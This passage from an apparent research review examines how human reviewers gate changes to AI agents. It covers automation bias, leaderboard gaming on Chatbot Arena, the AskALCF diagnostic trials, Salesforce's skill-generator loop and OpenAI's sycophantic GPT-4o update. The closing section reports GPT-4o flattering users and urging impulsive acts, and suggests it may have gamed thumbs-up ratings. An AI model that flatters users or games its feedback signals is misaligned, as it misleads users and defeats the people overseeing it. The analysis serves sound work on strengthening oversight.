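In general, if a share b of proposals is bad, and the reviewer accepts a share f of the bad ones and g of the good ones, the bad share of accepted changes is

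bf / (bf + (1 − b)g).

| Share of proposals that are bad | Bad share of accepted changes if 30% of bad ones pass | If 60% of bad ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% |
| 80% | 57% | 73% |

In the bottom row, most of the changes the reviewer accepts are bad even before anything adapts. A team in that position needs a better proposer or a sound filter before it can rely on the reviewer.

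Adding reviewers helps only modestly, and it helps less when they miss the same faults. If three reviewers each catch 70% of bad changes and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote catches 78% (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Suppose instead that a quarter of the bad changes contain a fault none of the three would notice, such as a false claim in a polished report, and that each reviewer independently catches about 93% of the remaining bad changes. Each reviewer still catches 70% overall, but the majority vote catches only 74%.

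The difference is larger if a single objection can block a change. Independent reviewers would then catch 97% of the bad changes, while those with the shared blind spot would catch 75%. But this rule also blocks more good changes. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of them, the three together block 27%. Giving the reviewers different evidence would be better, so that one reads the support agent's replies, another checks the payment records and the third calls some of the customers.

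### Deference to automated advice

A reviewer at a gate has often already seen a test score, an LLM judge's verdict or the agent's own account of its work. People can rely on such information instead of checking for themselves, a tendency known as automation bias.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. It reports differences in performance as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. That second gap was 0.27 for tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting a change.

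The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI did, the combination was 0.54 worse than the AI. For example, people identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, an AI system with 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions with 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people reached 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Whether the AI gave an explanation or a confidence level made no significant difference.

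These results are fairly encouraging for a gate where an LLM judge has failed to match the experts, since the reviewers there are probably better than the judge and may benefit from seeing its verdict. They are less encouraging where a company adds human approval to a judge that is already more accurate than the approver. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly measured performance on ordinary cases. In an improvement loop, the proposed changes may exploit the judge's faults, and deferring to it would then do more harm than these averages suggest.

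In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. People readily caught the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, and they were often highly confident when they missed them. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect.

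This is a bad sign for human gates, because a proposal usually reaches a person only after passing the automatic tests, so the remaining faults will mostly be silent. Practice may not help either. In earlier interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one person described checking an AI system's work at first and then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job. A reviewer who has accepted forty good changes in a row might do the same.

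*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's work. Here too, participants missed errors. With a detailed display of the agent's steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had a large effect. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they found errors faster and became more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A team that relied on reviewers' opinions of the interface would probably have called it a success.

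In a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers were often worried that relying too much on AI would make reviews shallower. But *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on how reviewers turn such concerns about AI-written code into decisions.

### Winning a vote by entering many times

Companies can game a ranking even when it is based on many people's votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a handful of companies knew they could test several variants of a model there in private and publish only the one that did best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the top score by about 50 points. If the scale works like chess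 ratings, that is equivalent to winning about 57% of comparisons with an equally good model.

This can happen even if the voters make no mistakes. Suppose a team writes 20 null edits to the support agent's prompt and collects 200 votes comparing each version with the original. Each version should win about half its votes, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. On average, the highest of 20 such results is about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The top version will therefore win nearly 57% of its votes on average, although it is no better than the original.

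If the versions do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The winner will lead by about 7.6 points on average, but only about 1.8 of those points are real, because true differences account for 24% of the variance in the results (4 / (4 + 12.5)).

The team should confirm the result by collecting new votes on the winner, just as it should use new data to confirm the best of several judge prompts. It should also record every version it tried, because a 57% win rate is much weaker evidence for the best of 20 versions than for the only one tried.

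A proposer can also exploit the inconsistency of single-reviewer decisions. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, one committee accepted 14.9% of the papers that the other rejected. If a bad agent change has a 30% chance of passing any one reviewer, and the proposer can resubmit it to new reviewers with trivial edits, it has a 66% chance of passing within three attempts. The gate should therefore show each reviewer the earlier rejections of similar proposals, even though this makes the new verdict less independent.

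### Remedies and their evidence

Most of the usual remedies for these errors are plausible, but none of the studies here tested any of them on changes to agents. The evidence comes from code review, oversight of agents' work, and scientific peer review.

In a **blind paired comparison**, a reviewer sees outputs from the old and new agents side by side without knowing which is which. The best evidence for hiding labels is from code review. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The engineers rated the code 0.15 higher on a standardised scale when it was labelled as a senior engineer's work. The AI label had no detectable effect. This may be because almost all of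 these engineers used AI to write code themselves, although some may not have noticed the label.

The seniority effect is small, and Butler and colleagues found that it did not change how many comments reviewers made. Hiding labels should make ratings fairer, but this experiment does not show that it would help reviewers find more faults. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), reviewers spent more time on code labelled as AI-generated but did not scrutinise it more closely.

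The case for pairing rests on Cortes and Lawrence's model. If the same reviewer scores both versions, that reviewer's general generosity cancels out, but generosity accounted for only about 9% of the variance in scores, while personal opinion accounted for about 46%. Pairing would also remove some of the variance from personal opinion if the reviewer's tastes apply equally to both versions. It doesn't protect against trying many versions and keeping the one that scores best, since Chatbot Arena already uses blind pairs and still has this problem.

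Cortes and Lawrence recommend clearer scoring criteria but did not test them, and they warn against removing subjective judgement altogether. NeurIPS reviewers in 2021 already had a form that described each point on the scale, and the two committees still disagreed on 23% of papers. They agreed less on which papers needed an ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Asking reviewers to flag any agent change that "raises safety concerns" could work just as badly. A more specific question, such as whether the change lets the agent spend money without approval, ought to produce more agreement, though a team should measure this with duplicate reviews.

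Wen and colleagues limited readers to three minutes and programmers to ten, so their study can't show how much extra time would have helped. The readers used the full three minutes, which suggests they would have liked more. At NeurIPS in 2014, reviews that arrived after the deadline were shorter and gave higher scores with less confidence. This fits the idea that hurried reviewers are lenient, but late reviewers may differ from punctual ones in other ways. More time is also of limited use to reviewers who don't know what to look for. The programmers who accepted wrong programs had used over nine of their ten minutes on average.

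**AI critiques.** A language model can point out possible faults before a person decides. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study of expert developers in which AI-written reviews helped people find more minor problems, but did not help them find more serious ones or save time. The AI comments redirected the reviewers' attention, which may partly explain this. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that developers adopted 16.6% of the suggestions from AI agents, a significantly lower rate than for suggestions from people. The adopted AI suggestions also made the code longer and more complex than people's suggestions did.

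Critiques may be more useful when they cover something that reviewers would not check themselves. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several remarked that the AI had found errors by reading the code behind a paper, and one wrote that a human reviewer would not have opened that code. For a change to an agent, a critic could read several hundred records of the agent's runs and pick out a few for the reviewer. But if the critic uses the same model as the proposer, both may miss the same problems.

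**A verdict before seeing the score.** A reviewer can record a verdict first, look at the automated score, and then decide whether to change it. Dissanayake and colleagues mention, but did not test, related methods called cognitive forcing functions, which make people think about a problem before or while they receive AI advice. There is a good statistical argument for recording a verdict first. If a reviewer and an automated judge each catch 70% of bad changes independently, and either can block a change, together they catch 91%. If the reviewer copies the judge, they catch 70%.

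Recording both verdicts also shows how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the score, and the team can later check whether the revised verdicts were better. The team should tell the reviewers what it finds, because a reviewer who never hears how an accepted change turned out has little chance to learn when to trust the score. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that research on human–AI collaboration should do more to include and test human learning.

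**Planted faults.** Planting bad changes can test human reviewers as well as automated gates. Butler and colleagues used code with planted faults, as did *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, and *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes planting small, realistic bugs in AI-written code for 917 students. Planting faults is therefore a well-tried way to measure detection. It is less clear whether knowing that some proposals are fake makes reviewers more alert.

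Measuring reviewers' accuracy would be valuable on its own, because their confidence is a poor guide to it. If a reviewer accepts 12 of 40 planted bad changes, the estimated false acceptance rate is 30%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The planted changes should pass the automatic tests, as real silent faults do, and the system must keep any that the reviewer accepts from reaching the live agent.

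A team can also use planted faults to test the other remedies on its own reviewers, for instance by giving them AI critiques for a random half of the planted changes. Small differences would be hard to detect. Even if critiques raised the catch rate from 70% to 85%, the team would need about 120 planted changes in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

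## Improvement loops built around expert review

A reviewer's task in the loop affects how much harm their mistakes do and how soon they run out of time. In some loops, a person scores every candidate, or chooses between two candidates while a model learns to predict the choices. In others, experts explain what is going wrong and then judge a few changes.

### Scoring every candidate

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods that keep a population of candidates, score each one, and produce the next generation by combining and randomly altering the best. In interactive evolutionary computation, a person supplies the scores. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001) traces the idea to the biologist Richard Dawkins, who in 1986 bred insect-like drawings by repeatedly choosing among mutated versions. The survey covers about 250 papers on subjects from music to hearing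 aids, where only the wearer can hear the result. In one project, three professional tasters helped search for a blend of five kinds of coffee bean that matched a target coffee, and they could not tell the final blend from the target.

Takagi calls human fatigue the biggest remaining problem. People can normally evaluate 10 or 20 generations at most, and each generation can include only as many candidates as fit on a screen or, for sounds, as a listener can remember. With 20 pictures per generation, 20 generations require 400 judgements.

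Judging an agent takes longer than judging a picture, because one reply reveals little about the prompt that produced it. If a supervisor reads 20 replies from each of 20 candidate prompts in each of ten generations, that makes 4,000 replies, or nearly 67 hours at a minute each.

Takagi describes several ways to reduce the evaluator's effort. Rating on five or seven levels instead of 100 significantly reduced fatigue, and simulations suggested that the loss of detail did little harm within the first 10 or 20 generations. A knockout tournament finds a winner among 20 candidates in 19 comparisons, though it ranks the losers unreliably. Another method learns from a person's past scores, predicts the scores of 200 new candidates and shows only the ten with the highest predictions. *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues, 2006) used such predictions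 in designing a tiny mechanical resonator.

Such predictions can go out of date, because people tend to score each candidate relative to the others in its generation. A picture that earned 5 out of 7 in the second generation might earn 3 in the tenth. In one study that Takagi cites, predicted scores worked well in simulation, but a test with people did not show a significant reduction in fatigue.

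Two other results suggest that scoring makes poor use of an expert. In a test on lighting a computer-generated scene, interactive evolution helped people with little or no experience but made no significant difference to experienced designers, who already knew what they wanted to change. In a system for reconstructing faces, users could also lock a feature that already looked right so that the search didn't change it. Each step then took 30% longer, but the whole search took less time and produced a closer likeness. Similarly, a support supervisor who can see that the agent misreads the refund policy would do better to say so than to score 20 replies 2 out of 7.

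### Choosing between pairs

People often find it easier to say which of two replies they prefer than to give either one a number. Lin, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback*, built a search that needs only such choices. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which each prompt x has a hidden score u(x), and a person prefers prompt 1 to prompt 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(u(x₁) − u(x₂))).

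If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 3 to 95%. Under this model, inconsistent choices are therefore normal when scores are nearly equal.

Only differences between scores matter in the formula, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The scores can therefore show which prompt in a collection is best, but not whether it is good enough to use. The model also gives each prompt a single score for everyone. Suppose one supervisor always prefers a single apology, another always prefers three, and each makes half the choices. The two prompts would get equal scores, as would two prompts that nobody can tell apart. The loop would keep collecting choices when someone should decide the policy instead.

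The search starts with a description of the task, from which a language model writes 200 candidate prompts. A small neural network learns to predict each prompt's score from the choices made so far. To form the next pair, the program first takes the prompt with the highest predicted score. The second prompt is the one with the highest value of

predicted score + ν × uncertainty,

where ν sets how much the search explores. Uncertainty is larger for prompts that differ from those already compared and from the first prompt in the new pair.

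Suppose prompt A has the highest predicted score, 2.0. Prompt B has a predicted score of 1.8 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and prompt C has a predicted score of 1.2 and an uncertainty of 1.0. With ν = 1, the formula adds the uncertainty to the predicted score, which gives 1.9 for B and 2.2 for C, so the person compares A with C. This comparison is informative because C might be much better than predicted. With ν = 0, the formula would choose A again and compare it with itself. The program retrains the network after each choice, and at the end it recommends the prompt with the highest predicted score among those it has shown.

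Lin and colleagues ran up to 150 comparisons on each of 30 simple tasks. On the antonym task, the search began with an instruction to add "un-" to each word, which was 45% accurate. After ten comparisons it had found "provide the opposite of the given words", which was 70% accurate. On a text-sentiment task, the best prompt so far scored zero after 60 comparisons and 90% by the 120th. On average, the method clearly outperformed the alternatives, including random search.

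These experiments used a simulated person rather than real people. The researchers measured each prompt's accuracy on 20 examples, converted it into a hidden score, and drew choices from the Bradley–Terry formula. They scaled the scores to a standard deviation of 10, so the simulated person would choose the better of two prompts one standard deviation apart more than 99.99% of the time. The choices also followed exactly the formula that the search assumes. When the researchers made the choices much noisier, all the methods performed about equally.

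A real supervisor would usually see one reply from each prompt, and a good prompt sometimes produces a poor reply. Given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed, 150 real choices would probably achieve less than 150 simulated ones. A team could test this with little effort by showing the same person some pairs again and checking how often they make the same choice. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer (2025)* instead aims to optimise prompts without labels, but a team that removes the person has to show that it can trust whatever replaces that person's choices.

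In Lin and colleagues' design, the person never needs to read a prompt or give a reason. If all 200 candidates omit the same rule about refunds, the person can only pick the less bad of two replies and has no way to add the missing rule.

### Diagnosing failures at a supercomputing centre

*AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that does collect reasons, at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, which runs supercomputers at a US national laboratory for researchers. Users ask an assistant questions, and it writes answers using passages it finds in the facility's documentation. A separate diagnostic system uses the logs to assign a cause to each bad answer, so that the right team can fix it.

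The diagnostic distinguishes failures of documentation, retrieval, prompt, model and tools. Suppose a user asks how to reach the internet from a compute node and gets a wrong answer. The diagnostic checks whether the retrieved passages were sufficient to answer the question, and whether the answer was anywhere in the documentation. If the answer was documented but not retrieved, retrieval failed. If it was not documented, someone needs to write a page. If the retrieved passages were sufficient but the assistant contradicted them, the model is at fault.

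The diagnostic checks a list of 28 rules in order, and the first rule that matches determines the cause. A language-model judge then searches the documentation independently and may propose a different cause. People improve the diagnostic by editing the rules, the judge's instructions and the conditions under which the judge may overrule the rules.

The "complete" flag on the facility's support tickets would have been a poor substitute for expert labels. When Jiang and colleagues analysed 2,211 ticket threads, they found that 18% of those with the flag had not been resolved, while 319 resolved threads had never received it.

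Three domain scientists labelled the cause of failure in a sample of real conversations, and a fourth settled disagreements. When they corrected the diagnostic, they also wrote down why, and these reasons can suggest a repair. A developer who reads only "This is a retrieval failure" learns only that the rules were wrong. If the scientist adds "The page on network access covers this, under the name 'proxy'", the developer can also see that the search for existing documentation may need more synonyms.

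The result was a set of 150 labelled turns, each one exchange in a conversation. The team froze the set and checks before every evaluation that nobody has altered it. Developers could use 98 of the turns to design changes and kept the other 52 for evaluation. Turns from the same conversation stay in the same group because they may share a fault.

If a reviewer leaves an item blank, the system records it as uncertain, never as agreement. Suppose a reviewer gets 100 diagnoses, confirms 60, corrects 20 and leaves 20 blank. Counting the blanks as agreement would give an agreement rate of 80%, although the reviewer confirmed only 75% of the diagnoses they answered. The true figure could be even lower, because people tend to skip hard cases. Counting blanks as agreement would also raise the diagnostic's score whenever reviewers were too busy to answer.

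The labels have weaknesses. About two thirds of the 150 turns have a label from only one expert, and Jiang and colleagues do not report how far the experts agreed beyond chance. The review screen also shows the rules' diagnosis and the judge's view before the expert decides. Experts may have deferred to either, as people sometimes do with automated advice. A blind second label on 30 or 40 turns would help measure this.

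### Sixteen trials

Each trial begins with a recurring error. A person proposes one limited change and names in advance the target turns it should correct and the control turns it should leave alone. The team then runs the revised diagnostic and decides whether to ship, revert or decline the change. The team accepts a change only if the targets improve and the controls stay stable.

Naming the targets first prevents a developer from crediting an edit with chance improvements. When the team tested a null edit, about 10 of 171 diagnoses changed. Some of those changes will be corrections, and a developer who looks for them afterwards can usually find a way to attribute them to the edit. But if three turns named in advance each have about a 6% chance of changing at random, the chance that all three change is about 1 in 5,000, assuming that they change independently.

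The team ran sixteen trials. It accepted three and rejected nine, and the other four were reference runs (the baseline, the null edit and two repeats). The table shows how many diagnoses matched the experts' labels after each accepted change.

| Version of the diagnostic | Design turns (98) | Held-out turns (52) | All (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 73 | 35 | 108 |
| Judge may overrule certain rules | 80 | 37 | 117 |
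| Revised checks for sufficient evidence and clarifying questions | 81 | 39 | 120 |
| Stricter rules on clarifying questions | 83 | 40 | 123 |

These figures measure how well the diagnostic identifies causes, not how well the assistant answers users. An accurate diagnosis helps users only if someone makes the right repair.

Jiang and colleagues observed that the rejected changes generally tried to make a judge reach a different conclusion from the same evidence, while the three accepted changes altered how the system interpreted or combined its evidence. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is a reason to check what evidence a judge is given before rewriting its instructions again.

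### What the null edit shows about the gains

The null edit changed the wording of a prompt but not its meaning. It changed 9 of the 171 diagnoses in one run and 11 in another. The system normally reuses stored model responses, but any change to a prompt makes it request new ones, which can differ. The diagnosis changed in both runs for only two turns, so the team could not remove the problem by excluding a few unstable cases.

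The first accepted change is largely unaffected by this noise. It reuses the judge's stored proposals and changes only the conditions under which they take effect, so repeating the run gives the same result. It corrected nine labelled diagnoses and made no correct ones wrong. However, if the experts had deferred to the judge when they wrote their labels, giving the judge more authority would raise agreement with those labels whether or not the judge was right.

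The next two changes each gained three turns overall, which is about what chance could produce. A null edit changed ten of 171 diagnoses, equivalent to about nine of the 150 labelled turns. If each changed diagnosis is equally likely to move towards the expert's label or away from it, a null edit will typically shift the total by up to three turns in either direction. The evidence for these two changes therefore comes mainly from the targets and controls.

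The held-out result, a rise from 35 to 40 of 52, is encouraging but not conclusive. Even if no held-out turn got worse, five turns that were equally likely to improve or worsen would all go the same way one time in 16. The held-out turns may also have influenced which changes were kept. Jiang and colleagues write that these turns played no part in selecting changes, but they also mention reverting one revision after "evaluation agreement" fell from 72% to 66%. If that refers to the held-out turns, at least one decision depended on them.

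This design requires less labeling because it reuses labels. The same 150 labels served all sixteen trials, whereas interactive evolution needs new scores for every candidate. But each further trial gives the developers another chance to fit the set by luck, so a team that continues for a year will need fresh labels.

Some of the noise can be removed before any trial begins. One part of the diagnostic uses a language model to break each user's question into several searches. The team had set the model's temperature to zero, which is supposed to make its output nearly repeatable, but the service that passed on the requests did not apply the setting. Two identical runs produced different searches for all 78 questions tested, which changed 16% of the diagnoses. The team now stores and reuses the searches. This makes versions easier to compare, but it hides variation that real users will encounter.

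### When to believe the judge

A common way to combine rules with a judge is to let the judge overrule the rules when its confidence is high. This worked less well than the alternatives in the AskALCF trials. Earlier in the project, Jiang and colleagues compared several policies on 99 design turns and 45 held-out turns.

| Who decides the diagnosis | Design turns correct | Held-out turns correct |
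|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 73% | 64% |
| Judge, if its confidence is at least 0.8 | 77% | 67% |
| Judge alone | 80% | 71% |
| Judge, if the rules relied on weak evidence | 81% | 71% |

The confidence figure reflected the type and amount of evidence the judge had found, not the probability that its diagnosis was correct. It was often highest when the judge and the rules already agreed, so it made no difference which of them decided. When they disagreed, the threshold blocked some useful corrections. The difference on the held-out turns is only two cases, so the percentages are less persuasive than this explanation.

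The team instead lets the judge overrule seven classes of rule, chosen because the judge can check their evidence itself. For example, if a rule returns the result that no relevant page exists, the judge can search for one. For the other rules, the system records the judge's disagreement for a person to review.

This policy was no more accurate on the held-out turns than letting the judge decide everything, and it wrongly sent five cases to the documentation writers, compared with one for the judge alone. Jiang and colleagues chose it because people can inspect the seven conditions and because the rules limit the damage if the judge gets worse. Those are sensible reasons, but a team with a better-tested judge might choose differently.

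### From a diagnosis to a repair

A correct diagnosis should lead to a repair that works. The diagnostic had found that the assistant often asked users for clarification when it already had enough information to answer, so Jiang and colleagues wrote a new prompt and tested it on 288 real questions with two models. They also ran the old prompt a second time as a control.

| Result on 288 questions | Old prompt | Old prompt, run again | New prompt |
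|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions, Claude Opus 4.8 | 145 | 128 | 101 |
| Clarifying questions, GPT-5.6 | 69 | 68 | 37 |
| Missing clarifying questions, Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Missing clarifying questions, GPT-5.6 | 15 | 17 | 24 |

For Claude Opus 4.8, a before-and-after comparison would have credited the new prompt with 44 fewer questions. Seventeen of those also disappeared when the old prompt was rerun, which leaves 27 to credit to the new prompt. Rerunning an unchanged system altered roughly a quarter of individual responses in these experiments, but many of these changes cancel out in an average. In one rerun, 27 of 188 turns changed, yet the overall rate moved by only 1.6 percentage points.

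The new prompt also made the assistant more likely to answer a question that did not name a computer when it should have asked which one the user meant. Beneficial changes outnumbered harmful ones by about four to one, so if an answer for the wrong machine does more than four times as much harm as an unnecessary question, the old prompt is better. The experiment cannot show how harmful a wrong answer is, but staff who deal with the consequences can make an informed estimate.

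The test also lacked a placebo, meaning a prompt with an irrelevant change of similar size. Without one, Jiang and colleagues could not tell whether the new instruction caused the improvement or whether another edit would have helped about as much. They did use a placebo when they tested a repair to the documentation. The assistant had no pages about certain AI coding tools, so they wrote one and inserted it directly into the assistant's context. The share of relevant facts in its answers rose from 7% to 20%, whereas it was 6% with an unrelated page of the same size.

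This was a best case because the assistant did not have to find the page. That step matters a great deal here because, across the wider set of questions, 76% of the facts missing from the retrieved passages were already in the documentation. New pages could have supplied at most the other 24%.

No knowledge change had yet been approved and merged into the live system. The loop can draft a page and a reviewer program can check it, but the loop's account lacks permission to merge the draft. AskALCF is therefore good evidence that experts can guide improvements to a diagnostic, but it provides no evidence yet about how such a loop changes the service users receive.

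### Learning from comments that reviewers already write

Labelling cases takes experts away from other work. Sechdeva's *Closing the Loop* describes a loop at the software company Salesforce that uses comments reviewers have already written. The company has an agent skill that generates other skills, which contributors submit as pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues can discuss before merging). Reviewers had kept making the same comments, such as that a skill did not state the limits of its task, and each comment corrected only one submission.

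The loop runs once a week, but only if at least 15 new skills have been merged and none of its earlier pull requests is still open. A program collects the reviewers' comments, discards irrelevant ones, and uses a language model to group those that make the same point. It ranks the groups by frequency multiplied by severity. An editing agent then changes the generator's instructions, with a limit of five improvements and 100 lines.

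The revised generator has to pass three sets of tests. The first uses 20 requests to check whether a generated skill activates when it should, with more than 80 other skills present. The second applies 21 fixed rules, such as those on names and formats. In the third, an LLM judge grades the quality of the text. Any regression stops the process. If the tests succeed, the loop submits the edit as a draft pull request for a person to review, a step that the loop in OpenAI's example doesn't have.

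The loop made changes in only two of six cycles. Three of the others stopped at the start for lack of new comments. Sechdeva interprets this as convergence, in which a better generator attracts fewer comments and the loop has less to change. In the seventh cycle, after a formatting convention had changed, reviewers of five pull requests pointed out the same outdated guidance, and the loop corrected it.

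Fewer comments also mean less signal. Sechdeva measures success by the decline in repeated comments, but these could decline because the generator has improved, or because reviewers have tired of commenting or started to approve work without reading it. He acknowledges that the method fails where reviewers rubber-stamp submissions. Planting a few faulty skills would help distinguish these explanations, because careful reviewers would still comment on those skills.

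Ranking by frequency can also cause teams to overlook rare, serious mistakes. A mistake of severity 10 that occurs once gets the same priority as one of severity 2 that occurs five times, and it may not occur often enough for the loop to act on it. Waiting for a mistake to recur is acceptable for naming conventions, but not for a skill that exposes customer data. Teams need a separate process for rare, serious mistakes.

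The rule that any regression stops the process is cautious, but chance can trigger it. If each of the 20 activation tests has a 2% chance of failing for no real reason, at least one will fail in about a third of runs. Sechdeva does not report testing a null edit, which would show how many good changes the loop discards this way.

Salesforce eventually wants new skills to merge without human review, once an automated reviewer is reliable enough. A similar loop already trains that reviewer on the suggestions people accept or dispute and the faults it misses. If people stop reviewing altogether, however, both loops lose their source of information. In the seventh cycle, for example, the loop detected the new convention from people's comments. Salesforce could keep getting this feedback by having people review a random sample of skills after the automated reviewer takes over.

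### A budget for review

An improvement loop can generate more proposals than a team's experts have time to review. Suppose it produces 40 proposals a day and a careful review of each takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take more than 13 hours. If an automated filter removes 70% of them, the remaining 12 take four hours to review. The review load in deployed systems may be quite different.

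The filter removes 28 proposals a day, and some of them may be good. Systematic errors matter more than random ones. For example, a filter that favours quickly resolved tickets will tend to remove changes that make the support agent ask a necessary question before it issues a refund. If it removes every such change, reviewers will not be able to tell from the remaining proposals that any are missing. Earlier attempts at filtering also give some reason for caution. Takagi reports that it proved very difficult to train a neural network to remove unmusical melodies before a person heard them.

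Reviewers can examine a random sample of the filter's rejects to find out what it is discarding. Suppose they look at three a day, which takes another hour. After 20 working days they have reviewed 60 of the 560 rejected proposals. If six of the 60 were good, the estimated error rate is 10%, which suggests that the filter discarded about 56 good proposals that month. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26 to 113.

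A filter with a 10% error rate can still discard a large share of the good changes, so the team should compare the number it discarded with the number that got through. Over the same month, reviewers saw 240 proposals that had passed the filter. If 100 of those were good, the loop produced about 156 good proposals in total, and the filter discarded 56 of them, or 36%. Whether this matters depends on what the discarded changes would have achieved. Losing 56 small improvements to a greeting matters little if the loop will soon produce similar ones, but losing the only proposal that fixes a recurring refund error is worse. The reviewers should therefore also look for patterns in the rejected proposals.

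The sample has to be random for this calculation to work. If reviewers checked only the proposals that the filter narrowly rejected, which are more likely to be good, the result would not apply to the other rejects. They can also check a few borderline cases if they count them separately. Mixing the sampled rejects with the other proposals and hiding the filter's decision would help keep reviewers from assuming that a reject must be bad.

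If experts have only four hours a day in total, the team can review nine proposals that pass the filter and three that do not. Passing so few requires a stricter filter, which will probably discard more good changes. Alternatively, the team can slow the loop down. Sechdeva's loop does not start a new cycle while its last pull request is open, so proposals cannot pile up while people are busy. Jiang and colleagues tested sixteen versions in their whole campaign, including four reference runs. Forty proposals a day are useful only if they contain more good changes than a shorter list would. A team can check this by asking the loop for its best ten and comparing how many proposals reviewers accept from each list.

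## Records from deployed systems: release decisions and review load

Researchers who test reviewers often know in advance which answers are wrong, but a company deciding whether to release a real change doesn't. Companies seldom publish accounts of how they made these decisions. OpenAI published two such accounts in the spring of 2025, after it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT.

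### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT‑4o update made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier the same week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

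OpenAI builds such an update from many small adjustments, which it tests separately and then combines. During training, several reward signals score the model's responses, for instance on correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, and one added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

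As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1 and each new signal has a weight of 0.2. Adding one new signal leaves the primary signal with 83% of the total weight. Adding three leaves it with 62.5%, a larger shift that a team would miss if it tested each addition separately.

Before release, OpenAI tested the combined model with offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, and A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The results of both generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI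 had to choose between those impressions and the good results, and it released the update because the users in the trial had liked it.

The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A slower, staged release would have exposed fewer people to the behaviour.

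OpenAI then changed its release rules, promising to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then it had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish known limitations even for small updates.

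### Two kinds of human judgement

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers' "vibe checks". That is a fair reading of OpenAI's account, but A/B tests also record human judgement. In this case they recorded users' quick reactions to the new model, while expert testers gave slower ones, and people at OpenAI decided which to believe. The episode therefore suggests that users' quick approval can be a bad guide to what is good for them, but it is poor evidence that people judge better than scores.

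The A/B tests were also not fully independent of the model's training. They counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had introduced training on those same ratings, so the good results may have come partly from gaming the ratings.

The expert testers correctly sensed a problem but did not identify it. OpenAI writes that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If OpenAI had held the update back over those concerns, it might have adjusted the tone and released a model that was still sycophantic. Asking each tester for a few of the replies that felt wrong would have given the developers something to investigate.

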